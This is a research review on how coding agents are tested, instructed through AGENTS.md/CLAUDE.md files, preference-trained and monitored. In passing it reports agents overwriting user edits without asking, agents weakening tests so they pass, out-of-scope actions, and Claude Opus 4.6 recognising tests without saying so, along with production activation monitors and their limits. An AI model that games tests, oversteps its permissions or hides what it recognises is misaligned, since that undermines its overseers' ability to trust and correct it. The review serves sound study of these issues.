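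Developers also disagree about whether problems should be fixed in the harness or in the model. In 168 of the 255 bugs that Chen and colleagues studied, users either submitted a change to the harness or complained about it. Developers merged a harness fix for 62 bugs and attributed 39 to the model. When Codex overwrote a user's edits without asking, the user suggested that the harness check whether a file had changed before modifying it. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". A developer who takes this view of injected instructions will leave the testing to the company that trains the model. That company may test well, but its tests won't appear in the agent's repository.

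Developers' testing habits probably play a smaller part. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 70% of the testing effort in agent projects went to predictable parts such as tools and workflows. Less than 5% went to the part where the model plans, and about 1% of tests involved prompts. A habit of testing predictable code is consistent with the scarcity of attack tests, but it should also make developers more likely to test permission rules and sandboxes, which are predictable too.

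### Whether popular projects represent the rest

Well-tested projects were also unusual in Hasan and colleagues' search, which found 7,074 repositories that use a toolkit for building agents. Only 1,957 had more than one contributor, and 1,144 of those had also lasted at least a month with regular commits. Of these active projects, 439 (38%) had at least two test files, whereas 87.3% of Dai and colleagues' projects had conventional tests.

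The comparison isn't exact, because Hasan and colleagues counted only Python files whose names start with "test_" and gathered their projects earlier, but these differences probably don't explain a gap of almost 50 percentage points. The 5,117 repositories with a single contributor may well have even fewer tests, although many must be experiments that nobody relies on.

The ten agents in Xiong and colleagues' study are less typical. Each had at least 10,000 stars and a runnable test suite, so the study couldn't include agents without tests. The mean coverage of 44% is therefore probably higher than the average for agent projects in general.

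Within that group, however, popularity is almost no guide to how well a project is tested. Kimi Code has the fewest stars of the ten, about 11,000, and the best tests. Browser Use has about 109,000 stars, but its tests run 28% of its model-dependent code. A developer choosing an agent would learn more from running its tests than from checking its star count.

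## Instruction files for coding agents

Most developers who use a coding agent didn't build it and can't easily change its harness. They can still tell it how to work on their project by adding an instruction file to the repository. This is a plain text file with a name that agents recognize, usually AGENTS.md, which many agents support, or CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's agent Claude Code reads. A short invented example:

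```
# Instructions for coding agents

- Build with `npm run build` and fix any errors before you commit.
- Never open the file `.env`. It contains passwords.
```

An instruction file loads automatically at the start of every session, so the model receives it along with the user's request, whereas a model card may go unread. Agents start each session with no memory of the project, so the file saves developers from repeating themselves.

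Developers can write the file themselves or have an agent draft it. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found that 11.5% of projects with such files had the opening line that Claude Code's drafting command produces. In 17.7%, the commit that created the file carried an agent's signature. The real share is probably higher, because some tools leave no signature and some projects forbid them, including 7.5% of those with rules about commit messages. These bans also make agents' work harder for researchers to count.

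### How many projects have them

Zarzycki's census covers 22,854 GitHub repositories that had at least 1,000 stars and recent activity in October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the top-level folder. Among the 89 repositories with the most stars, the share was 59.6%. The presence of a file doesn't show that anyone runs an agent on the project.

Instruction files are more common in projects that agents have already worked on. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 repositories that had received pull requests from agents, and found instruction files in 66.2% of the more popular ones and 50.2% of the less popular ones.

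Many projects keep several instruction files for different agents, and these can conflict. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections by hand and found that 16.1% contained different guidance. In Dawarich, a location-tracking application, one file specifies the tool Prettier for checking the format of JavaScript code, and the other requires Biome.

### What developers write in them

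*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories where agents had contributed. The typical file had a few hundred words. Developers had changed 59% to 67% of the files after creating them, depending on the agent, and the files mostly grew. The median change to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every type of file. In a sample of 100 later changes, 66 added instructions and 19 removed some.

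Two people then labelled the topics in 332 of the files:

| Topic | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, such as code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Building and running the program | 63.0% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |

The security figure corresponds to about 49 files, with a margin of error from roughly 11% to 19%. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues conclude that developers give agents few guardrails for writing secure code.

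Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026) later studied an older format for the code editor Cursor. In *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, they collected 12,110 files from 11,427 repositories. Most of the repositories were small projects with a single contributor, and 67.3% of the files had never changed. But in Zarzycki's census of popular projects, developers had edited 81.8% of the instructions after creating them. Developers apparently maintain these files when they maintain the project.

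Sun and colleagues also read 65 Cursor files closely, including 14 in the newer format, and found that about 4.4% of the coded passages concerned security or access control. This is a share of passages, while the 14.8% is a share of files, so the two figures are not directly comparable, though they are often compared. If every file had 25 passages and one of them was about security, 4% of passages and 100% of files would mention it. Some passages created risks themselves. One file documented a secret signing key that defaults to the word "banana" if nobody sets it.

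Some instructions concern the agent's conduct rather than the code. Zarzycki used language models to label 341,852 statements and found that about half of the projects with instruction files include an instruction for the agent to verify its work before declaring it done. Among files with rules about writing tests, 4.9% include a rule against weakening a test to make it pass. These figures are rough, because when Zarzycki labelled 60 statements without seeing the models' answers, Zarzycki's labels matched theirs on the broad subject area only 43% to 50% of the time.

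### Whether agents follow them

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested this with 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The instruction file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. A program checked each of 16,050 functions for the comment. This rule is easy to understand and check, and no agent would follow it by accident. In sessions without an instruction file, the agents added the comment to none of 1,669 functions.

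McMillan varied four features of the files, with 50 sessions for each combination tested. These are the results for the main model, Sonnet 4.6, on the main test project:

| Feature | Versions tested | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Position of the rule | Five places from top to bottom | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
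| Number of files | One, two and four | 68%, 68%, 62% |
| A contradicting rule in a second file | Absent and present | 64%, 64% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. A further analysis favoured no effect for length and contradiction. For position and number of files, the experiment could have missed effects smaller than about 6 percentage points. The result for length is reassuring because developers rarely delete old instructions, although some real files are longer than 500 lines.

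The task mattered much more. Agents added the comment to 84% of functions when building a button, but to only 45% when reorganizing an existing sidebar. They also tended to comply less as a session went on. The odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function. At that pace, a compliance rate of 80% would fall to about 69% after ten more functions.

The decline was uneven. When the agent built an analytics page, compliance in one type of file fell from 98% over the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth. In another task, compliance did not decline steadily. McMillan noticed this pattern only while analysing the data and says it needs replication.

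An agent may not follow a security rule at the same rate as a rule about adding a comment. Skipping a comment does no harm, and a model may take a rule about passwords more seriously. Newer models may also do better. The newest one tested, Opus 4.7, added the comment to 82% of functions in the standard setup, but it ran on a different version of Claude Code, and in 18 of 100 sessions with an instruction file it asked a question instead of writing code.

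Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also found some evidence in two real projects whose developers had added a rule to indent code by four spaces. Lines that broke the rule fell from 61% to 11% of eligible lines in AI-written commits in one project, and from 20% to 8% in the other. The researchers acknowledge that two cases can't establish the cause. A developer who cares enough to add this rule might also have installed a program that fixes indentation automatically.

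### Whether they help agents finish tasks

An agent can follow its instructions and still do no better at its task. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) reviews experiments on whether instruction files help and reports mixed results. Lulla and colleagues found that AGENTS.md files reduced the time agents took and the amount of text they generated. Gloaguen and colleagues, and separately Khatri, found little or no gain in task success and a higher cost. McMillan describes the Gloaguen result more negatively, as a tendency toward lower success with costs up by more than 20%.

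The file's contents may explain part of the disagreement. According to Ghimire and Damian, Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents follow explicit instructions well but that general overviews of a repository don't help. Zhang and colleagues found that prohibitions, such as a rule against rewriting unrelated code, helped most. But Zarzycki notes that in the same experiments random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones. If that result holds, some of the benefit comes from having any rules at all, and experiments should include a file of irrelevant rules as a placebo.

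Task success is also a poor measure of a safety rule. If a file requires the agent to ask before deleting data, the agent may finish fewer tasks unaided even though the rule is working as intended.

### Whether they describe the code correctly

An agent may act on a false statement in an instruction file without questioning it. In 3,602 such files from 3,346 projects, Ghimire and Damian checked path claims, which name a file or folder, and dependency rules, which limit which parts of a program may import which others.

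Most of the paths named in the instruction files were correct. A program failed to find 5.3% of the 41,090 paths, but when the researchers checked a sample of those, only 42% were real errors. The rest were mostly placeholders, examples and other text that didn't refer to a path in the repository. That gives an error rate of about 2.2%, compared with 3.5% for README files.

The dependency rules were less reliable. Of 184 rules the researchers could check, 33 (18%) were already broken on the day someone wrote them. In 26 of these cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. For example, one rule forbade business code to import a certain JSON library, but that code already imported it in 107 places, and all 107 imports remained at the end of the study. The developers had apparently described the design they wanted, often while moving away from an old library.

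The 18% is probably too low, because the program missed a violation in 5 of 40 rules that seemed to hold. At that rate, roughly a quarter of all rules would be broken. If developers write security rules in the same way, an agent might read that every request passes through a login check and rely on that, even though some of the code skips the check.

New violations were rare after developers wrote the rules. Ghimire and Damian confirmed violations in 5 of 1,728 commits with signs of an agent (0.29%) and 9 of 5,752 others (0.16%). The difference isn't statistically significant, and some of the other commits probably involved agents that left no signs. The low rates aren't strong evidence of compliance, since many of these commits may not have involved work that called for a forbidden import.

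### Written rules and enforced settings

The model usually takes the rules in an instruction file into account, but the file can't stop the agent if the model overlooks or misapplies one. Claude Code also has settings that its harness enforces. A "deny" setting blocks an action, an "ask" setting makes the agent wait for approval, and other settings run the agent's commands in a sandbox.

In the invented example, the developer could add a setting that denies access to `.env`. The harness would then not open the file, even after a successful prompt injection. If the setting covers only the agent's own tool for reading files, though, a script that the agent runs might still open `.env`, and the developer would need a sandbox to prevent that.

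Many rules have no equivalent setting. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, gives examples from real CLAUDE.md files:

| Written rule | Matching setting? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "do not run rails credentials" | Yes | A deny setting can block the command |
| "commit and push only when asked" | Yes | An ask setting can require approval |
| "Never commit secrets or tokens" | No | No setting inspects the content of a commit |
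| "delete the team only after all members have shut down" | No | The harness can't see whether they have |

Yan searched 481 public CLAUDE.md files for sentences with words such as "never" and "must", and a language model identified 870 of them as security rules. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 sentences. Only 4.4% of the security rules had a matching setting in Claude Code under a strict standard, which required the setting to cover the whole rule. The share was 14.3% by one practitioner's looser labels and 16.6% by the model's labels.

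These figures describe what Claude Code could enforce without extra code. Yan didn't check whether the developers had turned on any settings, so the projects may enforce less than 4.4% of their rules, or more by other means. For example, a developer can write a hook, a small program that the harness runs before an action, to search each commit for passwords. The strict standard also rejects partial matches that would be useful in practice. No setting can express the rule "run npm publish only when cutting a release", but a developer could require approval every time the agent tries to publish.

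The main problem Yan identifies is that developers get no feedback about which rules the software will enforce. Enforced and unenforced rules look the same in the file, and the agent doesn't show which are which. Unenforced rules can still be useful. Yan cites earlier work in which removing one sentence about the limits of a task raised an agent's rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%.

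### What silence about security means

Some files outside the 14.8% may contain security rules under another label, so the figure is weak evidence that most developers neglect security when they use agents. The 870 security rules in Yan's study came from 201 of the 481 files, or 42%. Yan counted any rule whose violation could expose data, cause damage or bypass an approval. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues would probably have classed a rule like "commit and push only when asked" as part of the development process. The samples also differ, and the 42% is approximate because the model made errors in both directions. Still, the share of files with security rules clearly depends heavily on how a security rule is defined.

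Developers may also enforce a rule outside the instruction file. A project with a sandbox, required reviews and automatic scans for leaked passwords has less need for written instructions covering the same risks. Some of the projects Ghimire and Damian studied enforce their import rules with a standard code-checking tool. Written instructions can also be outside the repository, since Cursor lets users and teams store rules in their own accounts. None of these studies measured how often developers handle security rules in these other ways.

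Finally, an agent may follow a rule that nobody wrote down. McMillan's agents added the comment only when told to, but they had no way to infer that rule. Avoiding passwords in public code is common practice, so a model can learn it in training. Few projects forbid agents to weaken tests, but maintainers of the other projects probably object to it too. This explanation is weaker for rules that depend on project details, such as which database tables hold customer data, because the model can't learn those details in advance.

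Neglect is still a plausible explanation for many projects, especially small ones whose developers never revisit the file. A mention of security doesn't prove much either. Sun and colleagues quote one passage, "Security best practices are followed", which gives the agent no specific instruction.

To separate these explanations, researchers could look for deny settings, hooks and automatic security checks in projects whose instruction files don't mention security. They could then give an agent tasks in those projects with a tempting but unsafe shortcut, such as copying a password into the code, and run each task with and without a written rule against the shortcut. If the agent avoided the shortcut equally often either way, leaving out the rule would have done those projects little harm.

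## Alignment methods in public models and applications

When an instruction file doesn't mention security, a coding agent's behaviour depends on how a company trained the model and on any checks around it. Alignment techniques like these reach users by three routes, and each leaves a different trace:

| Route | Who applies it | Trace in public repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Training on preferences | The model's developer, or someone who trains it further | Tags, the model card and sometimes training code; in an application, only the model's name |
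| Filters and guardrail libraries | The application's developer | An import, the name of a filter model, or a request to a moderation service |
| Checks on the provider's servers | The company that runs the model | Usually nothing beyond the code that calls the model |

### How preference training works now

The method that OpenAI tried on GPT-2 in 2019 is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The preferences can also come from another AI model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) covers a simpler and popular alternative, usually called DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Developers collect pairs of replies to the same request, with one reply in each pair marked as better, and adjust the model to reduce

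$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_w)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_l)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the better reply and $y_l$ is the worse one. $p_{\text{new}}$, $p_{\text{old}}$ and $\beta$ have the same roles as in the GPT-2 formula, so a larger $\beta$ again keeps the new model closer to the original. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

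The two models are identical at the start, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes $\log 4$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.626.

Nothing in the DPO formula is specific to safety. If the preferred replies contain better code, the model learns to write better code. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) analysed five widely used preference datasets. Two are general-purpose, two focus on helpfulness and one focuses on code. Some of the general-purpose pairs may involve harmful requests, but a DPO label alone doesn't show that a model was trained to refuse them.

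### The share of downloads with preference training

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, come closest to a direct count. They used Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025 to select the 200 most downloaded models of each week. The resulting 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Trained annotators labelled how developers had made each model. Models labelled as using RLHF accounted for 0.1% of downloads up to 2022 and 4.1% in 2025.

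The RLHF models' share of all downloads looks small because most downloads on the site are of models that don't generate text. Text generation made up 21.0% of downloads up to 2022 and 20.3% in 2025. If all the RLHF models generate text, their share of text-generation downloads rose from roughly 0.5% to about 20%.

Even 20% is probably too low, because the annotators labelled a derived model only by the training used to derive it. A chat model that has been quantized, or compressed to run on a laptop, keeps most of what the original learned from preferences, but it would be labelled as quantized and not as RLHF. Quantized models had 12.2% of downloads in 2025. If all of them were copies of preference-trained models and none already had the RLHF label, adding them would raise the 4.1% to about 16%. Some are surely copies of other kinds of model, so the real correction for quantization is smaller,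 but counting fine-tuned versions of chat models would also raise the RLHF share.

The annotators' list of methods also had an entry for reinforcement learning from feedback but none for DPO, so some DPO models may have been labeled "other" or some kind of fine-tuning. The rise since 2022 is too large for these problems to explain, but the 4.1% figure isn't a good estimate of how many downloaded models have had preference training.

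### How a census of tags would work

No one appears to have published a census of all Hugging Face models tagged as trained with RLHF or DPO, although the data are available. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected metadata for 1.86 million models, including tags that link derived models to their parents. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) started from 834,963 models and used a tag to find those made with a low-compute form of fine-tuning. A researcher could use tags to find models trained with preference methods, follow the parent links, and check a random sample by hand.

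The result would depend heavily on what the researcher counted. In this invented family, a company publishes a pretrained model and a chat version trained with DPO on safety data, and other people publish nine derivatives:

| Model | Number | Has its own DPO tag | Has DPO in its history | Still refuses harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat version | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
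| Compressed copies of the chat version | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Fine-tuned chat versions | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned pretrained model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 1 | 9 | 8 |

Searching for the tag would find one of the eleven models. Following the parent links would find nine, but one of those no longer behaves as expected from its history, so only testing the models would give the count of eight.

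Real metadata would add its own errors. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that 533,095 of about 1.05 million models (50.8%) had no task tag, so it would be hard to identify the language models among them in a census. Tags for training methods are probably even less complete. TRL, a Hugging Face library that implements DPO (*Navigating the Landscape of Large Language Models*, 2024), normally adds a DPO tag to models it trains with that method. A company that uses its own training code has to add the tag itself, so the census might miss a model with millions of users while including a hobbyist's experiment.

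Searching for imports of TRL wouldn't fix this, because most models on Hugging Face have no accessible source code repository, according to *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025).

A census of models also wouldn't show which applications use them. To find that out, a researcher would again need data that link models to GitHub projects, such as the PeaTMOSS dataset that Wu and colleagues mention.

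### Whether safety training survives fine-tuning

Laboratory studies commonly find that fine-tuning weakens safety training even when the new data are harmless. For this reason, *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ordinary fine-tuning as the baseline when it tests a remedy on four chat models. But people who publish models may choose different data and settings from those the researchers chose.

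*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested models that other people had published. Most of the detailed results concern derivatives of two small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. The tests used 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks, and three judges labeled each answer by majority vote. The table gives the drop in each score, in percentage points, relative to the Llama chat model. A negative number means the score improved.

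| Model | Safety | Resistance to cyber misuse | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama-3.2-1B | 17.5 | 34.5 | 13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | 14.2 | 29.9 | 12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | 5.7 | −4.3 | 12.0 |
| code-instruct | 3.1 | 2.1 | 12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | 2.0 | −16.2 | 9.9 |
| A version altered to refuse less | 1.9 | −0.7 | 1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | −6.2 | −11.6 | 5.4 |
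| Mean | 4.9 | 4.8 | 9.5 |

The means overstate the damage from fine-tuning because the first row is the model before chat training, which never had the safety training included in that stage. Excluding that row, the mean drop is 3.1 points for safety and 0.6 for cyber misuse.

Aegis-SFT-DPO is also unusual because its drops on all three measures are close to those of the pretrained model. Its makers may have started from that model and not from the chat version, in which case it never had the chat version's safety training. Its name suggests that they used DPO, so a census by name or tag would probably count one of the least safe models in the table as aligned. The other six models dropped by about 1.3 points on safety on average, and their resistance to cyber misuse improved by an average of 4.3 points.

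The safety score may not be very sensitive, either. One model that had been deliberately altered to refuse less lost only 1.9 points. The original may have refused fewer harmful requests than it was trained to, or a model this small may give poor answers that the judges don't count as harmful.

The four Qwen derivatives had no average drop in safety. Their main problem was that they refused more harmless requests. Safety training therefore may or may not survive when people fine-tune a public model, and the name of the parent model is a poor guide to whether it has.

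This audit can't show how common the losses are, because Han and Takahashi chose models partly for their good documentation and deliberately included some unsafe ones. It does show that a developer who picks a fine-tuned model should test it again. The model card may not help much, since Laufer and colleagues found that derivative models tend to have shorter cards with more template text than their parents.

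Developers may be able to recover some of the lost safety. Han and Takahashi made a small file of weight changes from the original chat model, which a developer can add to a derivative without further training. It raised the safety scores of the Llama models by about 8.5 points on average, although they don't claim that it would withstand an attacker who knows about it.

Other losses are deliberate: 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had intentionally removed safety training.

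### Filters that applications add

A guardrail checks what a user sends to a model or what the model sends back, and blocks or changes it if necessary. Guardrails appear in an application's code in different forms. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a Python package, so the code imports it. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and the code may contain only its name. OpenAI's moderation service runs on OpenAI's servers, so the code contains a web request or a call through the company's general library. A search for imports of guardrail packages would find only NeMo Guardrails among these three.

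No one seems to have counted how many applications use guardrail packages. The counts of safeguards in agent projects cover limits on actions, such as approval and sandboxing, and don't show how many projects filter text.

Download counts are weak evidence that some filters are popular. When Laufer and colleagues collected their data, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was Falconsai/nsfw_image_detection, which detects explicit images. They suggest that people may use it for moderation. But it isn't in the all-time top ten compiled by Longpre and colleagues, who counted each user at most once a day and included only downloads from a model's first year. Automated downloads could account for much of the raw total. People can also use the model to collect explicit images rather than block them.

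To count guardrails accurately, a researcher would have to list the packages, services and filter models that provide them, search applications for each one, and read a sample of the matches. Many matches could be false, since "moderation" is also an ordinary feature of forums. *The Invisible Hand of AI Libraries Shaping Open Source Projects and Communities* (2026) describes a similar search by Tufano and colleagues for uses of ChatGPT in open-source projects, in which only 467 of 1,501 apparent uses (31%) were real. Even real matches for guardrails might include some that only log harmful text without blocking it.

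Sometimes a guardrail leaves traces only outside the code, such as in pull request comments. *OneShield* (2025) describes an IBM guardrail that ran on the public repository of InstructLab, a project in which volunteers contribute training examples for language models. A bot checked each new pull request for content that broke the project's code of conduct, such as harassment. If it found a possible violation, it left a comment and held up the automatic merge until a person had looked. A researcher could count the comments and see what people decided, but could easily miss this deployment by searching only the imports in the project's Python files.

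Discussion threads are another possible source, but users seldom raise the subject there. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) labelled 662 threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face. Only 4 concerned bias or moderation, compared with 137 about access and licences. They excluded models whose discussions were mainly political or non-technical, which may be where people argue about what a model should refuse. The low count also doesn't show whether applications have filters, because developers can add them without posting about it.

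### Safety evaluation suites

Safety evaluation suites are benchmarks for how a model handles risky requests. For example, HarmBench tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, and XSTest checks whether it refuses harmless ones that sound dangerous. No one seems to have counted how many public projects run such suites.

Searching repositories for the suites' names and datasets turns up the same files in the code of developers testing a model before release, researchers writing a paper about a defence, and people checking that an attack works, so a match alone does not show why the suite was used. The prompts can also end up in training data, which would inflate later scores on the same suite.

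As with other benchmarks, an automatic check that runs the suite on every new version would be stronger evidence. But developers of large models probably run the suites on private systems and publish only the scores, so a search for such checks would mostly find small models and applications.

### Checks on the provider's servers

Many applications send requests to a model instead of downloading it. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs the model on its own servers. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which closed models account for 80% of usage, so this route probably matters more than the other two for most users. The company can add filters and monitors on its servers, and change them at any time, without a commit in the application's repository.

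One example started as published research. While a language model works on a reply, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a text description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Training doesn't directly require the description to be true or even readable, and the researchers used other methods to check what the descriptions seemed to show.

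Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model had recognized that it was in a test but didn't say so in its output. The researchers also published their training code and trained versions of the tool for popular open models, so anyone can count the repository's stars and forks or look for projects that use the code.

Those counts would miss the use that matters most here, which is monitoring deployed models. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic now runs monitors in production that rely on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. This is partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. Lindsey adds that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

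An application that calls Claude would look the same before and after Anthropic turned on such a monitor. Lindsey's statement shows that the technique is used outside research, but someone who mined public repositories in 2026 might find only a few experiments with the published code and conclude that it wasn't. The statement comes from the company itself, and it doesn't establish how much traffic the monitors cover or how often they catch anything.

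Only Anthropic, or outsiders with access to its systems, could supply those figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes some numbers on how well the company oversees the AI agents working on its systems. The company also plans to bring in independent evaluators, with about the same access as its internal risk assessment teams, to verify its safety practices and report incidents.
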